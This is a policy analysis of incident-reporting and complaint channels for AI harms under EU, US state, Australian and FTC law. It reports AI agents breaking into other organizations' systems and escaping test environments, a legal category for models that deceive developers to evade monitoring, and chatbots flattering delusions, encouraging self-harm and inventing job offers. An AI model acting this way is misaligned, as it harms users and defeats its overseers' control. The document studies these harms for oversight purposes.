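The company could also deny that anything malfunctioned. The European Commission's draft describes a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended and includes "unexpected system behaviour" as an example. An update that makes a chatbot flatter everyone, contrary to the developer's wishes, fits this description well. A chatbot that agrees with a suicidal user because its training rewarded agreement is harder to classify. Still, a company that forbids its chatbot to encourage self-harm would struggle to argue that it intended those answers. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, so it could hardly call such failures unforeseeable.

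The Act's text gives little support to a third argument, that one person's injury is not a systemic risk. Article 55 requires reports of serious incidents, and the definition in Article 3(49) includes harm to a single person. But that definition refers to AI systems, while Article 55 regulates models, and a company might contest the duty to report on that basis. The AI Office could settle the matter by stating that serious harm to one chatbot user is reportable.

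The outcome would be worse if a small company had built the chatbot on someone else's model. The model's provider, not the small company, would have a duty under Article 55, but it might never learn about the injury because the sister would naturally write to the company named on the app. The Code encourages signatories to make it easier for users and for companies that build on their models to pass on such information, but this depends on the small company's cooperation.

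Neither article requires the company to tell the sister whether it filed a report, but she can complain to an authority under Article 85. If she had found the conversation before her brother hurt himself, the company would probably not have had to report anything, because both duties apply only after harm has happened.

### Near misses and small harms

The Act deliberately imposes no duty to report incidents that are not serious. The European Commission's draft guidance calls this restriction an important filter, without which authorities would receive information about many incidents that do not require their attention.

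Critics can reply that the filter makes early warning harder. Major harm was rare in Wei and Heim's hospital example, and if it is also rare with chatbots, an authority that receives only reports of serious incidents will miss most early signs of a problem. It will also miss harms that never become serious for any one person. If a chatbot persuades thousands of people to skip one dose of their medication, most of them may suffer no lasting injury, and the company may not have to report anything.

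Mandatory reporting does create a burden, though. If the law required a separate report and investigation for every ChatGPT user who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, the AI Office could not read all the reports, and urgent cases would be harder to find.

This is a good argument against reporting every small harm separately, but not against reporting totals. EU law on medical devices already makes this distinction. Manufacturers must report serious incidents individually, along with any statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of less serious ones. The AI Act has no equivalent for chatbots. The Code asks signatories to include related patterns, such as data on near misses, in a serious-incident report, but a rise in near misses alone does not require a report. Regular totals would let the AI Office see such a rise without reading a report on every user.

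### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and fine a company up to 3% of its yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its first known cases concern AI agents that broke into other organizations' systems during testing, not harm to people using chatbots.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three other organizations, according to the same article.

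Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. On 14 October Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said that "our AI Office has started enforcing these rules". She did not name the companies, but said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Monitoring could also matter for consumer harm, because a company that monitors use poorly may not notice the incidents it has to report.

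By early December the Commission had not opened a formal investigation of either company. Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report that it might open one that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

These cases show the advantage of a regulator that can ask for more than a company volunteers. They are weaker evidence that the reporting duty works, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already made the incidents public and the victims were organizations that could investigate a break-in themselves. The AI Office is much less likely to learn about a person harmed in a private conversation unless the company reports the case. Neither Article 55 nor Article 73 appears to have led to a fine for a late or missing report so far.

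The cases may also fail because the Act exempts research activities. Constantin reports that lawyers doubt whether the Act covers the incidents, since both companies were still testing their models. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption matters less in the case of the man in Ireland, because the chatbot was already on the market when it encouraged him.

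## The case for letting users report directly to a regulator

In the Irish example, the AI Office learns of the man's injury only if the chatbot's company concludes that it must report it. His sister has the transcript and a strong reason to send it to someone, but neither reporting duty gives her any say in that decision. Supporters of direct reporting would let her write to a regulator herself.

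### Why go past the company

A company that decides whether its own failure must be reported has a stake in the decision. Terms like "serious" and "loss of control" are loose enough that it can honestly decide not to report.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, according to *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026). The suit alleges that OpenAI lost control of its AI systems in at least 80 undisclosed incidents, including the Hugging Face break-in, and that some of them involved access to personal information. No court has ruled on these claims.

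Even if these claims are true, they only partly support the case for user reports. An employee or outside evaluator could have reported an AI agent that escaped from a test inside the company, but a ChatGPT user could not have. OpenAI announced on the day of the suit that four independent evaluators would monitor its pre-release testing. User reports would instead cover harm that a user or relative can see but that the company does not consider serious or never reads about.

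The other argument is that a single public address would help people with no expertise. The Irish man's sister cannot be expected to know whether the chatbot is a medical device, how much computing power went into training its model, or which authority supervises it. Officials would work that out for her, as the US Coast Guard's National Response Center does for chemical spills and train accidents. The Utah mother had no such address and had to pick an agency herself.

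*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) gives a broader reason for wanting evidence from outside the company. It defends laws under which the government trusts AI companies to design their own safety practices but checks their claims. It lists making sure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government as work still to be done in California. Reports from users could help, since a government that hears only from companies has little to check their claims against.

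### California's portal

California already requires its Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to provide a way for both developers and members of the public to report a *critical safety incident*, under a 2025 law called the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The office's page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a secure portal where anyone can file such a report confidentially.

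The portal is of little use to most people harmed by a chatbot because of what the law counts as a critical safety incident. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) recognizes four kinds:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- harm results from a catastrophic risk
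- a developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that such a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

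The Irish man's injury does not clearly fit any of these definitions. Nobody stole the model, and only one person was hurt. His sister's best argument would be loss of control, since he suffered a bodily injury and the company presumably did not want its chatbot to encourage him. SB 53 does not define loss of control, but its opening findings mention it alongside hacking and biological attacks. This suggests the term refers to a model that escapes human oversight, not one that gives terrible advice in an ordinary conversation.

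Adding up similar cases would not meet the definition either, because it requires a single incident involving one of three kinds of conduct. Crises like the ones the New York Times found among ChatGPT users happened in separate conversations, and flattering a delusion is not one of the three kinds.

The threshold also excluded the Hugging Face break-in, which did alarm the state. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that California did not consider the break-in reportable under SB 53, probably because losing control of a model counts only if somebody is hurt. Letting more people file reports would not have helped here, because the problem was the definition.

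In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules in response to what *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (LAist, 2026) describes as alarm over rogue AI. Rules written to address rogue AI may do little for people harmed in conversations with a chatbot.

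### "Shall review" and "may review"

Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services "shall review" critical safety incident reports from developers and "may review" those from the public. The office can therefore leave every public report unread without breaking the law, and it is not required to reply to the people who file them.

There is a reasonable case for treating developer and public reports differently, but SB 53 does not require the office even to sort public reports briefly. Anyone can fill in a public form, and many of the people who do will be mistaken, joking or complaining about their subscription. A developer knows its own system and faces penalties for breaking the law. A small office that had to give both kinds of report the same attention could miss an urgent developer report while working through the rest. It could still sort every public report briefly without investigating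 each one.

The difference also affects what the state publishes. From January 2027, the office must write a yearly report for the governor and the legislature with anonymized and combined information about critical safety incidents. The text of the law reproduced by Counsel Stack limits this information to incidents the office has reviewed. If officials never review a report from the public, it need not appear in the yearly totals.

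Journalists would also have trouble finding such a report, because California's public records law exempts incident reports sent to the office, whether they come from a company or a citizen. If the Utah mother had sent her complaint to California's portal as a critical safety incident instead of to the FTC, the state could have refused to release it to Gizmodo.

A layperson may not know some of what the form requires. By law it must include the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. Giving those reasons requires a legal judgment. The law does not mention a transcript or the model version, which an investigator would need to examine a chatbot's behavior later.

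A less prominent part of SB 53 may be more useful to ordinary users: a developer releasing a new frontier model must publish a way for people to contact it. The Utah mother, who could not find a telephone number for OpenAI, complained before this law existed. The law would have entitled her to a means of contact, though not necessarily a telephone number or an answer.

### New York's portal

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It largely copies California's definitions but requires developers to report faster. The reports will go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services.

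DIGIT opened its online portal on 10 November 2026, but so far it is for large developers to register with the state. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), a blog post on the law, reports that the portal requires a login.

Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), DIGIT must set up a reporting mechanism for use by "a frontier developer or a member of the public". Bot Mutiny quotes the department as saying that people can report incidents once the law is in effect. New Yorkers therefore have to wait until January, and will then face much the same limits as Californians.

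| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Public can report | Now | From 1 January 2027 |
| Developer's deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that it occurred |
| Reports from developers | Office must review them | Office must review them |
| Reports from the public | Office may review them | Office may review them |
| Access under public records law | Exempt | Exempt |
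| Yearly summaries | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| If the state accepts a federal reporting rule instead | Developer need not send the state a copy | Developer must send the state a copy |

In both states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The last row could become important because both states may let developers follow an equivalent federal rule instead of the state's own. If California did this, developers' reports could stop reaching its emergency office, while New York would still get copies. The federal government is also hostile to state AI laws in general. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, notes that President Trump's December 2025 order set up a task force to challenge them.

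Under New York's RAISE Act, the attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation, including a failure to report an incident, and up to $3 million for each later one. The act does not give injured people a right to sue, although they may still be able to sue under other laws.

### New York's attorney general

The attorney general's office may be a better place than DIGIT to report harm from a consumer chatbot. On 17 November 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit, which will bring cases under the RAISE Act. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that the unit will also help enforce several laws that deal more directly with everyday harm. One requires chatbots to make reasonable efforts to identify and respond to suicidal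 thoughts. Others restrict harmful chatbot features for children and ban the distribution of harmful intimate images, including those made with AI.

These laws apply even when there are fewer than 50 victims. If the Irish man had lived in New York, his sister could have argued that the chatbot failed to respond properly to his suicidal thoughts, and the new unit would have had a law to enforce. Under the RAISE Act, she would have had to argue that the company had lost control of its model. DIGIT has to consider passing incident reports to the attorney general, so a report sent to DIGIT by mistake might still get there, but only if it is among the public reports that DIGIT chooses to read.

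The unit is not itself a reporting channel, and the announcement included no form for chatbot users. James's office already runs a whistleblower portal, but it is meant for insiders. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) explains that the office wants information about practices used to develop AI products and accepts anonymous complaints. A worker could use the portal to reveal that a company had ignored warnings about self-harm, but the sister knows only what the chatbot wrote to her brother.

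### The right to complain in the EU

European law gives the sister a more general right. Under Article 85 of the AI Act, any person or organization with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. She does not have to be the person harmed, and the harm does not have to reach any threshold.

Under Article 85 of the EU AI Act, a market surveillance authority must take a user's complaint into account in its surveillance work and handle it under its own procedures. The article sets no deadline and does not require an investigation, a decision or a reply. Under EU data protection law, by contrast, the authority must tell people about the progress or outcome of their complaint, and they can go to court if they hear nothing for three months.

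An Article 85 complaint must also concern a breach of the Act, and harm alone is not a breach. Most of the Act's detailed product rules do not apply to a general-purpose chatbot, because it is not a high-risk system. The sister could cite Article 5, which bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if this distorts the person's behavior in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. But her brother's distress might not count as a disability. She would also have to show that the chatbot exploited his distress, and the company could respond that it simply agreed with whatever he wrote.

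She might instead suspect that the company broke its duty under Article 55 to report his injury. The national authority has little power here, because the European Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models. The Act lets companies that build products on such a model complain to the AI Office about the model's provider, but it does not give ordinary users that right. If the national authority agreed with her, it could ask the Commission to act.

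Users may have trouble finding the right authority. Article 85 does not require a standard form, and the EU does not appear to have a common one. Each country chooses its own authorities, often several for different products, and many missed the August 2025 deadline for naming them. The AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025, but like the New York attorney general's portal, it is for insiders, in this case people with a professional connection to a model provider.

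### ChatGPT as a search engine

A second European law, the Digital Services Act, regulates online services that carry other people's content or help people find it. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU can be given extra duties. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a *very large online search engine*. The extra duties begin four months after a company is notified of its designation, so they apply to ChatGPT from December 2026.

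OpenAI must now assess, at least once a year, the serious risks that its service creates, including risks to public health, to children and to people's physical and mental well-being. It must take reasonable steps to reduce these risks, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to certain data. The Commission can fine it up to 6% of its yearly worldwide sales.

This covers much of what the AI Act leaves out. The assessment explicitly includes mental well-being, and a risk can count before anyone is hospitalized. A company that received hundreds of accounts of chatbots reinforcing users' delusions would struggle to leave them out of an honest assessment. It is less certain that the duties cover every conversation. ChatGPT's web search fits the search engine label well, but OpenAI could argue that the label doesn't fit a long private conversation about medication that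 involves no searching.

The designation does less for someone with a complaint. The Digital Services Act has several complaint rights, and they apply to different kinds of service:

| Right | Applies to a search engine? |
|---|---|
| Complain to a national regulator that the service broke the Act | Yes |
| Report illegal content to the service and receive its decision | No, only to services that store users' content |
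| Appeal to the service against its decision | No, only to online platforms |
| Take the dispute to an independent settlement body | No, only to online platforms |

"Mimi", the fictional 13-year-old in CCDH's test, could have used the missing rights when OpenAI answered only one of her 20 reports. OpenAI offers Europeans a reporting form, and some ChatGPT features, such as content sharing, might count as storage or even as a platform. But ChatGPT's designation as a search engine does not oblige OpenAI to answer a user who reports a dangerous reply.

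The one right that does apply is better than Article 85 in an important respect, because the regulator must assess the complaint. The sister can complain to Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's Digital Services Coordinator, and both she and the company have a right to be heard and to be told the complaint's status. A user elsewhere in the EU would complain to the coordinator in their own country, which can forward the case to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European base. But the complaint must allege a breach of the law, as under the AI Act. Only the Commission enforces the special duties for very large services, so a complaint about a poor risk assessment would also have to reach the Commission.

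### Australia's complaint service

Australia's eSafety Commissioner has for years taken complaints from individual internet users. They can use online forms to report cyberbullying of children, serious abuse of adults, intimate images shared without consent, and illegal or restricted material. The Commissioner can order a company to remove the material, usually within 24 hours. For bullying and adult abuse, the person must normally complain to the service first and can go to eSafety if the service hasn't acted within 48 hours. A similar rule would suit developer-first reporting of harmful AI behavior, because the developer could act quickly and the user could still go to a regulator if the developer didn't respond.

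Parliament designed the service for material that one person posts about another. It works for a schoolgirl whose classmates have used AI to make a fake nude picture of her, because there is an image to remove and there are people who shared it. When a chatbot gives someone harmful advice in a private conversation, there is no post to remove and nobody who shared it. Deleting the chat would not undo the advice and might destroy the evidence.

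Industry codes that took effect in March 2026 expanded eSafety's oversight of chatbots. They require companies to protect children from chatbot conversations that are sexually explicit or encourage suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, and people can complain to eSafety about a breach. The codes would probably have covered Mimi's conversations if she had lived in Australia. Because these rules are about children, they probably wouldn't apply if a chatbot told an adult to stop taking his medication.

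In November 2024, the Australian government promised a broader remedy, a *digital duty of care* that would require online services to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. A complaint would then no longer have to fit one of eSafety's categories. A right to sue would also help people whom a regulator had turned away, since they could take a company to court and demand its records through the court. But the duty does not appear to be in force, so neither the Utah son nor the Irish man could rely on it if they lived in Australia today.

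### Scope, awareness and staff

Critics of direct reporting can point out that these channels mostly cover the wrong harms. The American portals cover catastrophes, the Australian codes cover harms to children, and the European rights cover breaches of particular laws. Supporters can answer that legislators chose these limits and can change them. California could expand its definition to include serious injury to a single user while keeping the same portal, office and form. But the number of reports would then rise sharply, and the offices receiving them are small.

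Spangler reports that Governor Kathy Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee, a deputy director, only in September 2026. The attorney general's new unit was still hiring in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). OpenAI estimated that 560,000 ChatGPT users a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If one in a thousand of these cases led to a report, regulators around the world would have 560 reports to handle about one product from a single week.

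New York will charge large frontier developers for their own oversight, so it could pay for handling more reports by raising that charge. Finding officials who can tell a dangerous pattern from a strange conversation would be harder, because AI companies are hiring the same people. Some do choose government, such as Michael Chen, one of Ziosi's co-authors, who now works at California's Office of Emergency Services.

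Low awareness is at least as serious a problem. Only 10% of people in the European poll described earlier took a product problem to a government agency, even though those products' regulators have existed for decades. California's portal is on a page of the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center, under the initials TFAIA, and a worried parent is unlikely to search for either. The simplest fix would be to make chatbots display the regulator's address beside their own rating buttons, but SB 53 requires developers to publish only their own contact information.

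There is little evidence yet of how many people use these channels. Cal OES gives no count of the reports it has received, and New York has not started accepting reports from the public. There also appear to be no totals for complaints about chatbots under Article 85. California's first yearly summary may give some figures in 2027, but the law does not require it to separate the public's reports from the companies'.

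## The case for using consumer protection complaints

California's and New York's portals are new, hard to find and mostly meant for catastrophes. Supporters of consumer protection law see a simpler route. A chatbot is a consumer product, and the United States already has agencies that take complaints about such products and can force companies to hand over documents. The FTC has had power over unfair and deceptive business practices since 1938, and the states have similar laws. A person who complains under these laws doesn't need to know what a frontier model is or show that 50 people were in danger. The Utah mother described what ChatGPT was telling her son, and the FTC took her complaint.

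### How a complaint reaches investigators

Anyone can complain to the FTC, online or by phone, about their own experience or a relative's. The Utah mother probably phoned, since the record refers to her throughout as "the consumer".

The FTC's online form suits reports of fraud better than reports of bad advice. The National Elder Fraud Hotline's *Report Fraud to the FTC* (2026) explains that users first pick a category, such as an impersonator or a sweepstakes, or "Something Else" if none fits. They then enter how much money they sent, if any, and describe what happened. They can stay anonymous, but they can't save the form to finish later or attach documents, so anyone with a transcript has to paste it into the comments box. One person in the complaint file behind FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* had pictures of all the relevant texts and asked, "how can I send them to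 you???"

The complaint then goes into Consumer Sentinel, a database for law enforcement. The FTC gives free access to any federal, state or local law enforcement agency, and to some foreign ones. A state investigator in Utah could find the mother's complaint without asking the FTC. Private organizations such as the Better Business Bureau add complaints they receive but cannot search the database. Sentinel received 6.5 million reports in 2024, which the FTC sorted into 29 main categories. The agency deletes reports after five years, so the Utah complaint is due to be deleted in 2030.

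The FTC does not intervene in individual disputes. People who leave an email address get a confirmation number and suggested next steps, but an FTC spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency doesn't respond to each complaint. It uses complaints to decide where to investigate and to warn the public about trends, so filing one was unlikely to get the Utah mother the help she wanted. People outside the United States can file through an international complaints site. According to the site's notice, *How We Use and Share Your Data*, government agencies "may or may not" look at what they send.

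### What people complain about

Three news organizations have obtained chatbot complaints from the FTC. WIRED received 200 that mentioned ChatGPT, filed between January 2023 and August 2025. Gizmodo requested one year of complaints and received 93. FedScoop received about 200 concerning several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. The periods overlap, so the same complaint may well appear in more than one set.

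Only a handful of the people in WIRED's set described delusions or similar crises, and many of the others had ordinary grievances. The file that FedScoop published is similar. People complained that they could not cancel subscriptions or that an "unlimited" plan had limits. One user said ChatGPT produced their name and school after they had cleared its memory. Others reported losing months of work when an account closed. Many of the xAI complaints come from people swindled into buying fake "xAI" cryptocurrency and have nothing to do with Grok. Several users were upset that OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o in August 2025, and at least four of them filed complaints with nearly identical titles and demands. These look like a campaign, which anyone counting complaints would have to allow for.

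Some of the other complaints describe harm unrelated to billing. One man alleges that from May to August 2025 ChatGPT told him technology companies were considering him for a job. He says it gave him regular updates on a nonexistent hiring process, wrote two offer letters, one for $122,000 a year, and encouraged him to show them to his wife. A parent who talked to ChatGPT after a son's funeral reported that it "confessed" to having joked about sexually assaulting a child. The parent immediately deleted every conversation, keeping only screenshots. In Gizmodo's set, a Virginia user in their sixties had gone more than 24 hours without sleep, believing that assassins were coming. Other people blamed ChatGPT's instructions for a sick puppy and for burned skin.

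Nobody has verified the claims in these complaints, and some can't be true as told. One complainant believed that nearly 5,000 screenshots proved OpenAI had run a secret psychological experiment, because ChatGPT had admitted it. Several others also offer a chatbot's confession as their main evidence, but a chatbot that agrees with whatever a user believes will also agree that it is guilty. Dismissing these complaints as delusional could still be a mistake. A chatbot that has persuaded someone that they are the subject of a secret experiment may have done real harm, even if the complaint is wrong about the cause. Only the transcript could show whether this happened, and the FTC's form has no good place for one.

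The complaints are also few, and they can't show how common any harm is. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users when Gizmodo published its set, so WIRED's 200 complaints, gathered over more than two and a half years, amount to one for every 3.5 million users. Complaints are also hard to sort because many entries in FedScoop's file have labels such as "Other" or "Tech Platform Misconduct", which would group an account of a breakdown with a refund dispute.

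### Which harms fit the law

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decisions, even if the company didn't intend to mislead anyone. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that injury.

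The FTC's authority over deception covers everyday complaints well. When a customer alleges that an "unlimited" plan cut them off after 100 messages in a week, the FTC can compare the advertisement with the product. It did something similar with DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human one. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. The same reasoning would apply to a company that told parents its chatbot was safe for teenagers when its own tests had shown otherwise.

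It is harder to hold a company responsible for statements its chatbot makes up. In one of the complaints Gizmodo reported, a chronically ill user in Pennsylvania wrote that ChatGPT had repeatedly promised that human support staff were on their way to help. According to the complaint, ChatGPT had contacted nobody, and the user's blood pressure rose dangerously during the wait. The false promise plainly mattered, but OpenAI could argue that it never made the promise itself and that it warns users ChatGPT makes mistakes. A Canadian tribunal rejected a similar argument in 2024, when it held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about fares, but that chatbot was answering questions about the airline's own tickets.

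Unfairness is the better fit for the Utah complaint. The FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness treats risks to health and safety as substantial injury. It also counts a small harm to many people, such as the thousands of skipped medication doses that the EU's AI Act might leave unreported. Because the law covers practices that are "likely to cause" injury, the agency can act before anyone is injured.

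OpenAI could still contest the other two conditions. It might argue that a user can avoid the injury by closing the app or asking a doctor, but that is a poor argument about a man in the middle of a delusional breakdown. It might also argue that ChatGPT's benefits to hundreds of millions of people outweigh the injury. The FTC's best answer would be to challenge something narrower than the whole chatbot, such as releasing an update without testing it for sycophancy, because skipping a test has few benefits.

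Other harms fit consumer protection law poorly. The 1980 statement says that emotional distress alone will not ordinarily make a practice unfair, which weakens complaints from users grieving for GPT-4o, and perhaps the one from the bereaved parent. Some people complained about antisemitic posts by Grok, but offensive speech does not necessarily mislead or injure consumers in the sense the law requires, and the US constitution limits what the government can do about it. A single bad answer, such as the one that made the puppy sick, is unlikely to amount to a *practice* unless other users have received similar ones.

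### Complaints from organizations

Advocacy groups and academics use the same agencies differently, filing complaints that name the law, identify the practice that breaks it and ask for a specific remedy.

In March 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit research group, asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI and stop further commercial releases of its GPT models. That July the Washington Post published a 20-page demand for information that the FTC had sent to OpenAI as part of an investigation. The FTC has never said publicly that the center's complaint was the reason for its demand, and OpenAI continued to release models.

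The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group, asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI in 2024. The FTC does not appear to have taken any public action in response.

The Belgian complaint concerned Chai, an app for talking to AI companions. In 2023 the Belgian press reported the suicide of a man who had spent weeks confiding in one of its chatbots. Pierre Dewitte, a legal researcher at KU Leuven, later complained to Belgium's data protection authority about Chai's maker. He argued that a company that processes personal data to run a companion chatbot must design it to limit the risks to its users. He published the full complaint with its supporting evidence. The authority does not appear to have announced a decision.

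These complaints are much easier for an agency to use than the ones in FedScoop's file. Dewitte's included evidence that other people can still examine, while the Utah mother's included none. But the organizations mostly had no injured person to put forward, and the FTC had several in its Sentinel database. Somebody would have to connect the organizations' complaints to those people, and neither the center nor EPIC could search Sentinel for cases like the Utah son's.

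### What the FTC has done

The FTC's main tool is the *civil investigative demand*, a kind of subpoena that can require documents, written answers and testimony before the agency decides whether to sue. The 2023 demand to OpenAI covered a data leak and false statements ChatGPT had made about real people. It also required OpenAI to describe the complaints it had received about such statements. A regulator can therefore demand information about complaints that went to the developer first, which a public database can't do. The investigation has not led to any public charges.

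In September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into AI companions under a different power, which lets it order companies to supply information for a study even when it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. It sent orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots. Among other things, it asked how they tested for harm to children and monitored it after release. The FTC does not appear to have published its findings yet.

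In the third and widest investigation, the FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was looking into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over safety risks (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). Two weeks later it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each, covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. It also sent such demands to people at other AI companies, though it would not name them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

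The public record doesn't establish whether user complaints prompted any of these FTC actions. Commissioners' statements accompanying the 2025 orders referred to press reports about chatbots and young people. The 2026 demands look like a response to AI agents breaking into other organizations' systems, and coverage of them hardly mentions ordinary users. But CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* dates the investigation to the summer, and Walker reports that it was already under way when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. Something else must have prompted it, and the FTC has not said what. When FedScoop asked whether the agency was using the complaints in its file to investigate any AI company, the spokesperson did not say.

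Nobody outside the FTC can show that users' complaints caused a particular AI investigation. Investigators seldom reveal how a case began, so the lack of a known example is weak evidence either way. In other fields, Sentinel reports do lead to cases. The FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026) credits them with helping the Justice Department bring a civil fraud suit.

### State attorneys general

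State attorneys general enforce their own consumer protection laws, and in 2026 several went to court while the FTC was still collecting documents. In June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. On 14 October eight more filed separate suits: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), their central allegation is that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. OpenAI replied that no system is perfect but that its protections for young users lead the industry.

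Utah is not one of the eight states suing, but its best-known complaint is much like the claims in their lawsuits. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards. A judge who ordered safeguards could make OpenAI change how ChatGPT responds to people like the mother's son. No court has ruled on the claims yet.

It is unclear how much complaints contributed to these cases. Idaho's and Iowa's attorneys general are listed as sharing their residents' complaints through Sentinel, and all eight offices are entitled to search it. Florida's attorney general relied at least partly on journalism, citing an Axios report about undisclosed security incidents when he asked a court in September to restrain OpenAI.

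States can also press companies without suing. In December 2025, dozens of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and other AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional" answers and asked them to set up procedures for reporting and responding to such incidents. The letter was not binding, but the attorneys general who signed it can still issue subpoenas.

### Discretion, delay and politics

The most basic objection is that an agency can ignore any complaint. Consumers sent the FTC 3 million fraud reports in 2025, and it brought 40 actions against fraudulent schemes in its 2025 fiscal year, or one for every 75,000 reports, according to Orrick's *FTC testifies before Congress on fraud prevention and consumer protection* (2026). The ratio understates the effect of the reports, since one action can stop a scheme that cheated thousands of people, and other agencies bring cases from the same database.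 But bringing so few actions does favor harms that produce many similar complaints with a dollar figure attached, and a few scattered accounts of psychosis filed under "Other" are easy to miss.

Enforcement is also slow. The Utah mother complained in March 2025, and the first state sued OpenAI 15 months later. The FTC's 2023 investigation of OpenAI has produced no public result in more than three years. Lawyers who started from the released complaints would have to rebuild evidence that users have deleted and model versions that the company has withdrawn. This process is far too slow to stop a harm in progress, whereas OpenAI took five days to withdraw its flattering update.

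The objection with the most recent evidence is that politics can influence which cases the FTC pursues. In March 2025 President Trump removed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, leaving only Republicans. His AI Action Plan, published that July, called for a review of investigations begun under the previous administration and of past orders that might burden AI innovation. Following the plan, the FTC in December cancelled its own 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews. Less than a year later it sent AI companies 50-page demands for documents. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, now co-chairs the president's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI safety incidents. Anthropic warned investors that it expected to keep receiving disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thinks the FTC's focus on the company appears to confirm this. OpenAI received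 a demand of the same length, so there is little evidence so far that Anthropic was singled out. But an agency that can drop an AI case to suit the White House's growth agenda can also open one against a company the White House dislikes, and users' complaints may have little to do with either decision.

Every outside channel needs somebody who can make the developer produce its logs, test results and internal warnings, and then make it change something. Consumer protection agencies can do this, unlike public databases and research groups. They act under laws that have survived decades of challenges, and they can start without waiting for a legislature to define an AI incident. The FTC's power to collect money is limited, because it generally can't fine a company for a first breach of Section 5 and the Supreme Court narrowed its power to win refunds in 2021. But it can still obtain orders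 that control how a company behaves for years, and in some past cases it has made companies delete models they had built on improperly collected data.

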